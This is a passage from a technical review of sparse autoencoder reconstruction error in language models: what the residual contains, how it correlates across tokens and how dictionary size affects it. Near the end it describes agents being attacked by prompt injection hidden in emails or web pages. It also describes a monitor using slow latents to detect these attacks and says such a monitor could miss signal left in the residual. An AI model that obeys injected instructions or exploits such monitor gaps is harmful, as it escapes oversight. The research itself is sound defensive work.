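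If the nonlinear FVU stays constant while a wider SAE lowers the total, a smaller share of the residual can be predicted from the activation. For layer 20 of the 9B model, the fitted curve that Shi and colleagues reproduce gives a total FVU of about 0.31 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.22 for one with a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear parts are about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.155, the linear part of the larger SAE is only about 0.065, and the predictable share of its residual drops from a half to 30%. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens, where the linear error shrank as width grew while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

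Engels and colleagues conclude that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly distortion that the SAE introduces. If so, wider dictionaries would remove much of the linear error but little of the nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the regressions with SAEs trained on medical text and found a smaller linear part and a larger nonlinear share.

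### Do the two parts behave differently?

Engels and colleagues ran several further experiments to check whether the split is meaningful. They first repeated the length regression on each part. The activation's squared length could be predicted almost perfectly, and the linear error's squared length could be predicted better than the nonlinear error's. This fits their view that the nonlinear error contains fewer features.

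They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of the residual from the 16,000-latent SAE. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error about 0.59, so neither explained half of the variance in its target. To compare how interpretable the latents were, they had a language model describe 1,000 latents per SAE from examples of text that activated each one. The model then used only the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other text. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

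Next they tested how each part affects the model's output by patching in x̂ plus only that part. Each part recovered the lost cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. However, the later layers can partly adapt to the missing residual. In a master's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) froze SAEs and fine-tuned the model around them, which reduced the extra loss by 30 to 55% without restoring the residual.

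Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had mixed results. Gradient pursuit, the slower search for better latents that slightly lowered total FVU, left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. A better search should have reduced the nonlinear error if most of it came from the encoder selecting poor latents, so any distortion must come mainly from something else, such as the dictionary or the limit on active latents.

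The other attempt used reconstructions of the three components that add up to a layer's residual stream: the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. These predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the whole residual. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues caution that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is computed partly from that reconstruction.

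### Two controls

A high R² is weak evidence about what the residual contains, as principal component analysis (PCA) illustrates. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. A truncated PCA keeps the top k directions and drops the others, so its residual is the part of the activation x that lies in the dropped directions. This residual is an exact linear function of x, so R² is 1 and the nonlinear error is zero whether those directions contain a thousand rare features or only noise.

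R² also does not measure how good a reconstruction is. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed activations better than PCA with 64 components, even though only the PCA residual is perfectly predictable from the activation.

The second control is a perfect dictionary. Let x = s + n, where s is the sum of all the features and n is noise uncorrelated with them, and let the reconstruction be exactly s. The residual is then n. If the features have variance σs² in every direction and the noise has variance σn², the best linear prediction of n is a fraction of x, and

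R² = σn² / (σs² + σn²)

In directions where noise makes up a tenth of the variance, R² is 0.1. In directions that contain only noise, σs² is zero and R² is 1. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, but features occupy only half of them and noise is a tenth of the variance there, the average R² is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. This is close to the "about half" that Engels and colleagues report, even though the dictionary in this example has no missing features, so linear predictability alone can't distinguish missed features from dense noise.

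The regression on length is more informative. Gaussian noise of constant strength is equally likely to point either way along any direction, so its squared length is uncorrelated with every linear function of it. The same cancellation hid the squared input in the system identification example. Such noise would give an R² of about 0, so it can't by itself explain the observed 0.70 to 0.95. Noise that varied in strength might explain these values. If it were stronger in code than in prose, for example, a direction that indicates code would help predict its length.

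Comparing SAEs of different widths gives better evidence for missing features. On the fitted curve, going from 16,000 latents to a million removes about 30% of the smaller SAE's residual variance, so at least that much had structure that a dictionary could learn. Widening an SAE helps much less on unstructured data. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise. The fitted exponents imply that doubling the width reduced the error by about 3% on the noise, compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small.

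### What the split does to each part

The perfect dictionary also shows that linear error can contain features the SAE has already captured. When noise makes up a tenth of the variance in every direction, the linear error is 0.1x, a scaled-down copy of the activation, and features already in the dictionary account for 90% of the error's variance. An SAE trained on this error could find many interpretable latents even though the dictionary is missing no features. The Gemma residuals are less extreme, since the cosine similarity between prediction and activation was only 0.5. Still, the 5-point advantages of the linear error are weak evidence of missing features, because captured features could also contribute to them.

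The residual is x − x̂, and a linear map can predict x perfectly from itself, so any part of the residual that a linear map fails to predict must come from x̂. The nonlinear error is therefore, apart from its sign, exactly the part of the SAE's reconstruction that is not a linear function of the activation. Every useful SAE probably has such a part, because its encoder sets most latents to zero. This part need not be a mistake, since even the perfect dictionary has a total FVU of 0.1, of which 0.09 is nonlinear error.

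The same thing happens when the missing part consists of ordinary features instead of noise. Suppose that learned and missing features are uncorrelated and spread evenly over the same directions, as they might be in superposition, and that the learned ones have a share q of the total variance. If the SAE reconstructs the learned features exactly, then

total FVU = 1 − q

FVU(nonlinear) = q(1 − q)

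The nonlinear FVU is zero for an empty dictionary and for a complete one. In between, it follows a parabola that peaks at 0.25 when q is one half.

This explains a test result that puzzled Engels and colleagues. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 present at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some features. They added no noise or distortion, so they expected no nonlinear error. Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together followed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle.

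They suspected that random directions were too unlike real ones, and the method did work in a more realistic test. They took an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, passed them through the SAE again, masked some latents, and added known amounts of Gaussian noise. Noise added before the SAE represented the dense component, and noise added to its output represented distortion. The method's estimates of these two quantities correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method can therefore measure distortion when features are arranged like an SAE's latents, but not when they are arranged at random. Nobody knows which arrangement is closer to Gemma's.

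With a total FVU of 0.31, the formula gives a nonlinear FVU of 0.21, more than the roughly 0.155 measured. Ordinary features in superposition could therefore explain all of the measured nonlinear FVU. They are a less natural explanation for why it stays constant, because the formula predicts a fall from 0.21 to 0.17 over the range of widths where the measured value barely changed.

### Interactions between features

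A decoder can only add up its latents' directions. If the network gives a combination of features its own direction, the dictionary needs a separate latent for that combination, or the part the sum misses ends up in the residual. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) tested a decoder with additional terms for products of two or three latents. Its example is Starbucks, which latents for "star" and "coffee" might jointly represent.

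If missing products caused much of the residual, the new terms should have reduced it. They reduced it in only three of twelve comparisons across four language models, and the error rose in seven. With TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 1.65. Single latents did become more useful for classifying text, with the average score rising by about 8%. The interactions seem to have changed how the SAE divided up the activation more than how much it captured. However, the design allowed only a limited set of interactions, so a more flexible decoder might recover more.

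Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested for interactions by predicting the residual from an SAE's latents, using both linear terms and products of pairs of latents. On OpenLLaMA-3B, adding this prediction reduced the error on held-out text by 23.4%. Linear terms contributed 95.5% of that reduction and products only 4.5%, or about 1% of the original error.

The large linear contribution is suspicious because a decoder is already linear in its latents, so adding a linear correction is the same as changing the decoder. If the decoder had been the least-squares fit for these latents, a linear term would have had nothing to correct. Claflin's baseline used only the 250 strongest latents and had an error of 0.37, well above the 0.14 reported for the SAE after training. Much of the gain may come from compensating for the dropped latents. In both studies, simple products explain very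 little of the residual.

### Curved features

A feature that follows a curve produces nonlinear error even when nothing else is wrong. Suppose the network stores a quantity as an angle on a circle, and the SAE's dictionary has eight evenly spaced directions around that circle, with one active at a time. If the SAE uses the nearest direction at the best strength, the residual averages 5.0% of the squared length. Only 5% of that residual is linearly predictable, so the other 95% counts as nonlinear error. With 16 directions, the residual falls to 1.3%. Two neighbouring latents together could reconstruct every point exactly, but the SAE would have to use two of its limited number of active latents for one feature.

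In this example, the nonlinear error is structure that the dictionary missed and a better one could capture. More complicated shapes are harder to fit. A few latents span a flat region, and a curved surface bends away from it in proportion to the curvature and the square of the distance. If a surface bends into more directions than the allowed active latents can cover, some error remains however wide the dictionary is.

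Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated the curvature at each layer by fitting a flat surface to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours, then to its 200 nearest, and measuring how much worse the second fit was. Layers with higher curvature gained less from additional latents. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the differences between layers in how quickly error fell with width, and 87% when they predicted each layer from the others. Curvature also changes with depth, so they compared it with predictions based only on a layer's position. Measures of geometry predicted the results for blocks of layers left out of the fit better than all of these did.

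In a language model, curvature and the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally tend to rise together. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained in the largest SAEs. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

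This makes curvature a plausible reason why some error remains in wider SAEs, but the link to nonlinear error is indirect because Zaher and colleagues did not separate nonlinear error from the rest of the residual. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs were also the furthest from fully trained, so part of their remaining error may come from insufficient training.

The curved features a network uses are not necessarily in the residual. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually between points such as Wednesday and Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes. The SAEs they examined often captured a curve by spreading it across many latents, some responding to a narrow range of values and others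 to a wide one. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a curve and leave a small residual even though no single latent describes the curve. A researcher who reads latents one at a time would miss such a feature.

Several groups are building decompositions for features with more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) assigns each feature a subspace instead of a single direction. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the usual latents with quadratic functions of the activation. Bilinear autoencoders and SAEs have different targets, so their reconstruction errors are not directly comparable and can't yet show how much of an SAE's residual is curved structure.

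### Dense features

Engels's thesis emphasizes dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, more than the original study did. It suggests that SAEs systematically miss certain subspaces containing such features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied dense features that SAEs do learn. They defined a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

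Dense latents are caused by something in the activations themselves, although many researchers had suspected they were accidents of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. Hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because latents can't be negative and it takes two to cover both directions along one line.

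Some dense latents had identifiable functions. One pair was unusually well aligned with directions that have little direct influence on the next token, but removing the pair changed how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible tokens.

These results are indirect evidence about the residual, since they concern directions that SAEs captured. They would also explain the linear error better than the nonlinear error, because a linear map from the activation can easily predict a dense feature that the SAE misses if the feature has a direction largely to itself.

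Other dense latents tracked a token's position within its sentence or paragraph, or stayed active over long stretches of text. Some of the long-active latents seemed to represent the topic of the current passage. One pair of latents switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, it often wrote more about the topic that the direction tracked in that text. A language model judge could usually match the output to examples from the same text, with 2 to 5% of cases unclear. When the examples came from other texts, 53 to 80% were unclear. If the residual contains similar features, its values at neighbouring tokens should be correlated, but a regression on one activation at a time would not detect that correlation.

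## Correlation across tokens: what earlier text explains about the residual

A standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so a topic or instruction that it has no latent for could be missing from the reconstruction at hundreds of tokens in a row. Researchers have run a limited independence test for such gaps, using earlier latents as the inputs, but they have apparently not run a whiteness test.

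### What the training objective assumes

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the SAE loss contains an assumption about time. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising exp(−loss), which can be read as a probability. Over a text of T tokens, it is

product over t = 1 to T of exp(−‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖²) × exp(−λS(z(t)))

The second factor acts as a prior, which specifies how likely different latent strengths are before the data is seen. It has one term per token, and each term involves only that token. The loss therefore treats the latents at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution, which implies that the number of active latents has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

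The first factor splits in the same way, which amounts to treating residuals as Gaussian noise that is independent from one token to the next. A whiteness test would check this assumption.

Activations in real text don't fit the assumption about latents. Lubana and colleagues measured two language models on passages from the Pile. Activations varied in steadily more dimensions as position increased, and the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depended on where in the text they were. An artificial signal with constant statistics showed neither pattern. If later tokens contain more information but the SAE can use no more latents to represent them, the residual should grow with position. That would fit Engels and colleagues' observation that SAEs reconstruct the first 200 tokens of a passage more easily than later ones.

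Lubana and colleagues also found that a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. They measured this by projecting the activation onto the space spanned by the 500 earlier activations. The projection uses the current activation to choose 500 coefficients, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how well context alone predicts the activation. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 500 random directions in a space of that size would capture about 22% of a random vector. A module they trained to rebuild activations from the context explained only 29 to 40% of the variance. Context clearly explains a large part of the activation, but neither result shows how much of the residual it explains.

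An independence assumption in the loss also doesn't make the trained latents independent across tokens. If activations are similar at neighbouring tokens, the encoder will often activate the same latents at both.

### Predicting the residual from earlier latents

The most direct test is in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026). They trained two types of SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 20 active per token. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Matryoshka trains a small dictionary nested inside a larger one.

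They then froze each SAE and added a correction based on the latents active τ tokens earlier:

corrected x̂(t) = x̂(t) + D(w ⊙ z(t−τ))

Here w has one weight per latent, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a latent for cooking had strength 10 at the previous token and a weight of 0.07, the correction would add 0.7 times that latent's direction to the current reconstruction. Luo and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each lag on 200 documents and scored them on 100 others:

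share recovered = 1 − Σ‖x(t) − corrected x̂(t)‖² / Σ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖²

| Model and SAE | Recovered at lag 1 | Recovered at a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) |
| Gemma 2 2B, both types | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) |

The control used the same targets but took the earlier latents from shuffled documents, built by joining sentences from different sources. The share recovered was slightly below zero at every lag, as expected when useless weights fit chance patterns in the first 200 documents. The gains with real context are therefore genuine but tiny. The BatchTopK SAE leaves about 27.1% of the variance unexplained in Gemma, and the correction at lag 1 lowers this to about 27.0%.

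These figures are a lower limit on what earlier text explains, because the correction lets each earlier latent add only its own direction, with the same weight everywhere. A feature absent from the dictionary would go undetected unless its direction overlapped with that of a learned latent. Luo and colleagues loosened this restriction by letting each latent also add the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight with the most similar directions helped more than choosing the eight that tended to be active nearby in the text, which did only slightly better than choosing random latents with the same amount of overlap.

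This pattern suggests that the gain comes from weakly present latents that miss the cutoff at one token, which leaves their contribution in the residual. If such a latent was active one token earlier, it is probably still weakly present, and a small positive weight restores some of its contribution. At lag 1, between 76 and 91% of the fitted weights were positive. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found such lapses in other SAEs. For a typical latent, 5 to 11% of active runs were followed by a single inactive token before the latent became active again. If this explanation is right, much of what the correction recovers belongs to features already in the dictionary.

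### SAEs with a memory

Luo and colleagues went on to build memory into the SAE itself. In their persistent SAE, each latent j has a state h that combines its previous value with the encoder's current output a:

hⱼ(t) = pⱼhⱼ(t−1) + (1 − pⱼ)aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Each persistence coefficient pⱼ is learned, up to a maximum of 0.999. Suppose the encoder gives a latent a strength of 10 at one token and zero afterwards. With p = 0.13, roughly the median in Pythia-160M, the state is 8.7 at that token, 1.1 at the next and 0.15 at the one after. With p = 0.9, it starts at 1 and takes seven tokens to fall below 0.5. Most latents decayed quickly. A few slower ones followed topics, such as a Gemma latent with a coefficient of 0.92 that responded to cosmology.

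If much of the residual were information carried over from earlier text, this memory should shrink it. It barely changed:

| SAE | Unexplained in Pythia-160M | Unexplained in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 6.9% | 27.1% |
| Persistent | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| BatchTopK, 20 largest entries only | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Persistent, 20 largest entries only | 7.9% | 31.1% |

The persistent SAE's state had about 500 nonzero entries per token, because old activity fades gradually. Even with all these entries, it did about as well as an ordinary SAE.

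Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, uses a much larger memory. It splits each activation into a part that an attention module builds from earlier tokens and a sparse part for new information. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 73% of the activation variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK. The version that Luo and colleagues trained, with about 20 active latents in the sparse part, explained 62%, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. These methods change which latents describe the context, but so far they have not made the residual much smaller.

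The change in latents may still be useful for monitoring. Luo and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They took records of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B and replayed them through Gemma 2 2B, which served as the monitor. All the attacks in the test had failed, so the monitor could not succeed just by detecting a malicious action. They trained linear probes at the last token of the untrusted text and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later.

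At the first position, detection was most accurate with fast latents and ordinary SAEs. At later positions, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal. Luo and colleagues also asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activation along a direction built from the slow latents. This shifted its answer towards "yes" more than pushing along directions from ordinary SAEs did.

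A slow state changes little from token to token, so a probe trained on it should transfer more easily to later tokens. If a probe fails at a later token, the information may still be there, encoded differently. Luo and colleagues did not probe the residual, so it could still contain some of the signal that the ordinary latents lost. A monitor for harmful intent that reads only latents could miss that signal.

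### Why activations stay correlated

To explain why activations far apart in a text resemble each other, Cagnetta and Acevedo propose that a network represents abstract properties of the text in the same directions for as long as those properties apply. More abstract properties apply to longer stretches of text.

They first checked this on an artificial language with a known structure. Its grammar starts from one symbol, replaces it with two, replaces each of those with two more, and continues until there are 32 tokens. Each hidden symbol produces a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. In a five-layer transformer trained on this language, the correlation between layer 4 activations fell in steps as the lag between tokens grew. It dropped by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. The drops occur where the earlier token leaves one of the hidden symbols'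 blocks.

The hidden variables in real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE latents in their place. They counted how many tokens in a row each latent stayed active in five language models. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each passage, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the increase did not happen just because some latents were active more often. In all five models, layers with longer runs also had more strongly correlated activations.

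They then removed a single persistent latent's direction from the activations during one of its long runs. This lowered the correlation by 3 to 13%, whereas removing a non-persistent latent lowered it by less than 1%. Part of that difference is probably due to size, since in the one case where they compared the two, the persistent latent accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length.

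Some of the correlation doesn't fade with distance. It comes from an offset shared by every token in a passage, and it remains after shuffling. A residual could have the same two components, one that depends on the order of the text and one that is constant across a document.

### Three different claims

These findings do not necessarily show that the residual is correlated over time. Activations may be correlated over time, earlier latents may predict the residual, and earlier residuals may predict later ones, but each of these can be true without the others.

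Suppose an activation is the sum of a learned feature with variance 8, a missing feature with variance 1 in a perpendicular direction, and noise with variance 1 spread over many directions. The SAE reconstructs the learned feature exactly, so the FVU is 20%. The table gives values at lag 1, and "persistent" means a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens.

| Case | Correlation of activations | Residual variance that earlier latents explain | Correlation of residuals |
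|---|---|---|---|
| Only the learned feature is persistent | 0.72 | 0% | 0 |
| Both features are persistent and unrelated | 0.81 | 0% | 0.45 |
| Neither is persistent, but the missing feature is a scaled copy of the learned feature's previous value | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The first two cases look almost the same if we measure only the activations, although the residual is white in one and strongly correlated in the other. The third resembles the engineer's one-term model. Luo and colleagues' correction would recover nothing in any of the three cases, even the third, where earlier latents predict the residual but in a direction perpendicular to their own.

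The quantity that would test the last claim is the residual's autocorrelation:

r_e(τ) = average of (e(t) − ē)·(e(t−τ) − ē) / average of ‖e(t) − ē‖²

where ē is the average residual. It is 1 if each document's residual stays constant from token to token, and 0 if the residual is white.

No published study appears to report r_e for an SAE. The closest result comes from Cagnetta and Acevedo, who used an artificial language and fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from all the known variables. In layers 3 and 4, the autocorrelation of the leftover part made up 30 to 44% of the total at lags 1 to 3, and 4 to 9% at lags 4 to 7. No variable was missing from the regression, and the leftover part consisted of combinations that a sum can't represent. A correlated residual therefore doesn't have to mean that a feature is missing. These figures come from one grammar and one training run.

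Cagnetta and Acevedo also have indirect evidence from real SAEs. During long runs of persistent latents, they removed the contribution of every active latent from the earlier tokens and left the last token intact. Between 32% and 56% of the correlation remained, which they attribute to imperfect reconstruction. This test compares earlier residuals with a later activation, so it is closer to an engineer's negative-lag check than to a whiteness test. It suggests that something in the residual is still present several tokens later. But the later activation includes both a reconstruction and a residual, and the test doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from each.

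Other researchers assume whiteness instead of testing it. Lubana and colleagues assume that the sparse part of Temporal Feature Analysis is independent over time, but acknowledge that it may not be. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, by Song, Sun and colleagues, extends the SAE so that latents can influence later latents. Their proof that the method can recover the true model requires noise that is white over time, but that noise enters the latents, and their model has no reconstruction residual.

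### A usable whiteness test

Using the formula for r_e requires several precautions, including one against shrinkage. Shrinkage leaves a scaled-down copy of the activation in the residual, so the activations' autocorrelation would carry over to r_e even if the dictionary were complete. Refitting the decoder by least squares before the test would remove this effect.

Position can also create false correlations. If the average residual changes over the course of a text, nearby tokens will share an offset unrelated to the text's content. Cagnetta and Acevedo correct for this in activations by subtracting the average at each position, and the same correction would work for residuals. They also found that in some layers of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction error. Researchers would need to exclude such tokens, because otherwise r_e would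 mostly reflect them.

Repeated words are a third source of false correlation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that an activation is usually very similar to the one the model produces when it sees only the last token. A word that appears twice is therefore likely to leave a similar residual both times. If half of the residual's variance depends only on the current token, and two tokens 20 apart are the same word 2 percentage points more often than chance, repetition alone would make r_e about 0.01. Subtracting each token's average residual, estimated on separate documents, would remove most of this correlation. Repeated phrases could have a similar effect at short lags.

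After these corrections, three controls would help locate the source of any correlation that remains:

| Control | What it preserves | What a correlation in the control indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Pair each residual with one from another document, keeping both positions | Effects of position | The correction for position is incomplete |
| Shuffle the residuals within each document | The document's average residual | Something is missing throughout the document |
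| Run the model on sentences taken from different documents | Continuity within a sentence | The effect needs only nearby words |

The third control uses Luo and colleagues' shuffled text, but runs the model on it from the start. The control latents in their correction experiment had no connection to the target text, so the experiment could show only that real context was necessary and couldn't separate the effect of the current sentence from that of the wider document.

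Even a carefully corrected r_e compares each direction only with itself. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a network doesn't have to keep a variable in the same direction at every position. To detect a change of direction, we would need the full matrix of correlations between coordinates, which for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304², or about 5.3 million, entries at each lag.

With a regression, we don't have to inspect them one by one. We could predict the whole vector e(t) from e(t−τ) and report a single R² on held-out documents. Using 150,000 tokens, as Engels and colleagues did for their regressions, would give 65 samples per coefficient in each equation. The regression can also detect more than r_e. In the second case of the toy example, multiplying the previous residual by the best constant explains 20% of the current residual's variance. A regression that weights directions separately could explain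 40%, because it can ignore the noise. Adding the current and earlier latents as predictors would then show whether the past residual contributes anything beyond them.

Averaging over documents would still hide a state that is rarely active. If the state made up 20% of the residual's variance in one document out of a thousand, it would add only 0.0002 to r_e. Scoring each document separately, by the squared length of its average residual, would be more sensitive. Over 1,000 tokens, this score would be about 0.1% of the residual's variance if the residuals were white, and about 20%, or 200 times as much, if a constant component made up 20% of the variance. Ordinary topics would also produce high scores, so someone would have to read the highest-scoring documents to find out what they have in common.

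## Choosing dictionary size and sparsity, and testing on new data

Engineers who find structure in a residual usually add a term to the model and run the tests again. With an SAE, they would increase its width or its L0, which together act as its model order. Either change usually shrinks the residual, but widening the SAE may never remove all of it, and a smaller residual may not mean that the SAE describes the network more accurately.

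### The scaling law and its constant term

The idea of a residual that no wider SAE can remove goes back to a scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active on each token, the law is

FVU = A × n^(−α) + B

A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but B depends only on k. The formula gives these values:

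| Latents | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Constant term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. With 16.8 million latents, the constant already accounts for two thirds of the error. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the constant by only 11%.

Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why there should be a constant, but including it made their curves fit much better. The constant can't be a true limit, because they also point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with k = 1 by having a latent for every direction. It therefore describes the range of widths they trained. Over that range, an error that fell extremely slowly would look the same as one that didn't fall at all.

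In later work, Zaher and colleagues could estimate a constant at only six of the 68 layers they studied, because fitting a curve with a constant requires at least three widths and most layers had two. Within each model, the constant was higher in layers where the activations were more curved and varied in more dimensions, but six layers are too few to establish the pattern. They also leave open whether the constant would remain at unlimited width.

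*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers another way that curved features could slow progress. It models an SAE as dividing its latents among features, some of which have several dimensions. Adding latents to a common curved feature keeps lowering the error, so a wider SAE might use its extra latents on that feature and leave rare features in the residual.

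### How a worse dictionary can leave a smaller residual

Cross-validation would detect a useless term in the simple fitted system, but an SAE with the wrong latents can have lower error than one with the right latents, even on new data.

One way this happens is splitting. A small SAE may have a single latent for text in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A larger SAE may instead have one latent for the digits in base64 text and another for the letters, with no general base64 latent. In a related problem, absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S might be inactive on the word "short" because a latent for that word activates instead.

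Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces both to the training objective by analysing an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular latents, each with strength 1. The penalty is proportional to total strength, which is 2 here. A single latent pointing along the sum would give the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Giving each combination its own latent therefore lowers the loss as long as latents are available, so splitting continues as the SAE gets wider.

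The same analysis shows what an unlimited dictionary would leave over. With a loss of ‖e‖² plus 2λ times the total strength, suppose the residual at one token has length r. A new latent along that residual with strength s changes the loss by

s² − 2s(r − λ)

This is negative for a small s only if r is greater than λ. With unlimited width, every residual would therefore have a length of λ or less. The researcher chooses λ, so we could learn nothing about the network from that limit.

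An L0 that is too low causes a different problem, because the SAE can then lower its reconstruction error by mixing features in one latent. Suppose most tokens contain neither of two perpendicular features A and B, and the rest divide equally between A alone, B alone, and both, each with strength 1. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. If the latents point along A and B, the SAE reconstructs A alone and B alone perfectly but misses one feature when both are present, so the average squared error on tokens with either feature is 0.33. If the latent for A tilts toward B, to (0.85, 0.53), the SAE reconstructs A alone slightly worse but the combination much better, and the average error falls to 0.13.

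The tilt also makes the fault harder to find. When both features are present, the correct dictionary leaves a residual that has squared length 1 and points in the direction of the feature it dropped. The tilted dictionary leaves a residual with a squared length of only 0.11. The engineer's correlated inputs had the same effect, because one term could compensate for a missing one.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this on artificial activations with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, an SAE learned all the features. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features together, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features at the same L0. In a smaller example, an SAE started at the correct solution with a slightly low L0 moved away from it during training. Raising L0 later in training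 did not fully repair the latents.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the right L0. In the artificial case, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also most useful for classifying text at roughly that L0. In one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one.

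Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Luo and colleagues tested for correlation across tokens using public SAEs with about 20 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, roughly a tenth of the number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest for that layer. The residuals of these SAEs may therefore differ considerably from those of an SAE with a better L0.

Too high an L0 can also shrink the residual while making the dictionary worse. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Raising k from 4 to 13 made the reconstruction error 34 times smaller, but the share of features with a close match in the dictionary fell from 100% to 11%. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had latents that matched their direction but were never active when the feature was present.

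### Charging for complexity

AIC and BIC would not prevent these errors. The Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 16,000 and one million latents had FVUs of 0.31 and 0.22, and the larger one has about 7.4 billion more weights. If we count every activation coordinate of a billion tokens as a sample, the larger SAE's lower error improves both criteria by about 1.2 trillion points. The penalty for its extra weights is about 15 billion points under AIC and 214 billion under BIC, so the larger SAE still scores better on both.

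Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the number of tokens. It would have to be about 80 times smaller for AIC to favour the narrower SAE, and about 6 times smaller for BIC. Even then, the criteria would only help prevent overfitting, and splitting also lowers the error on new data.

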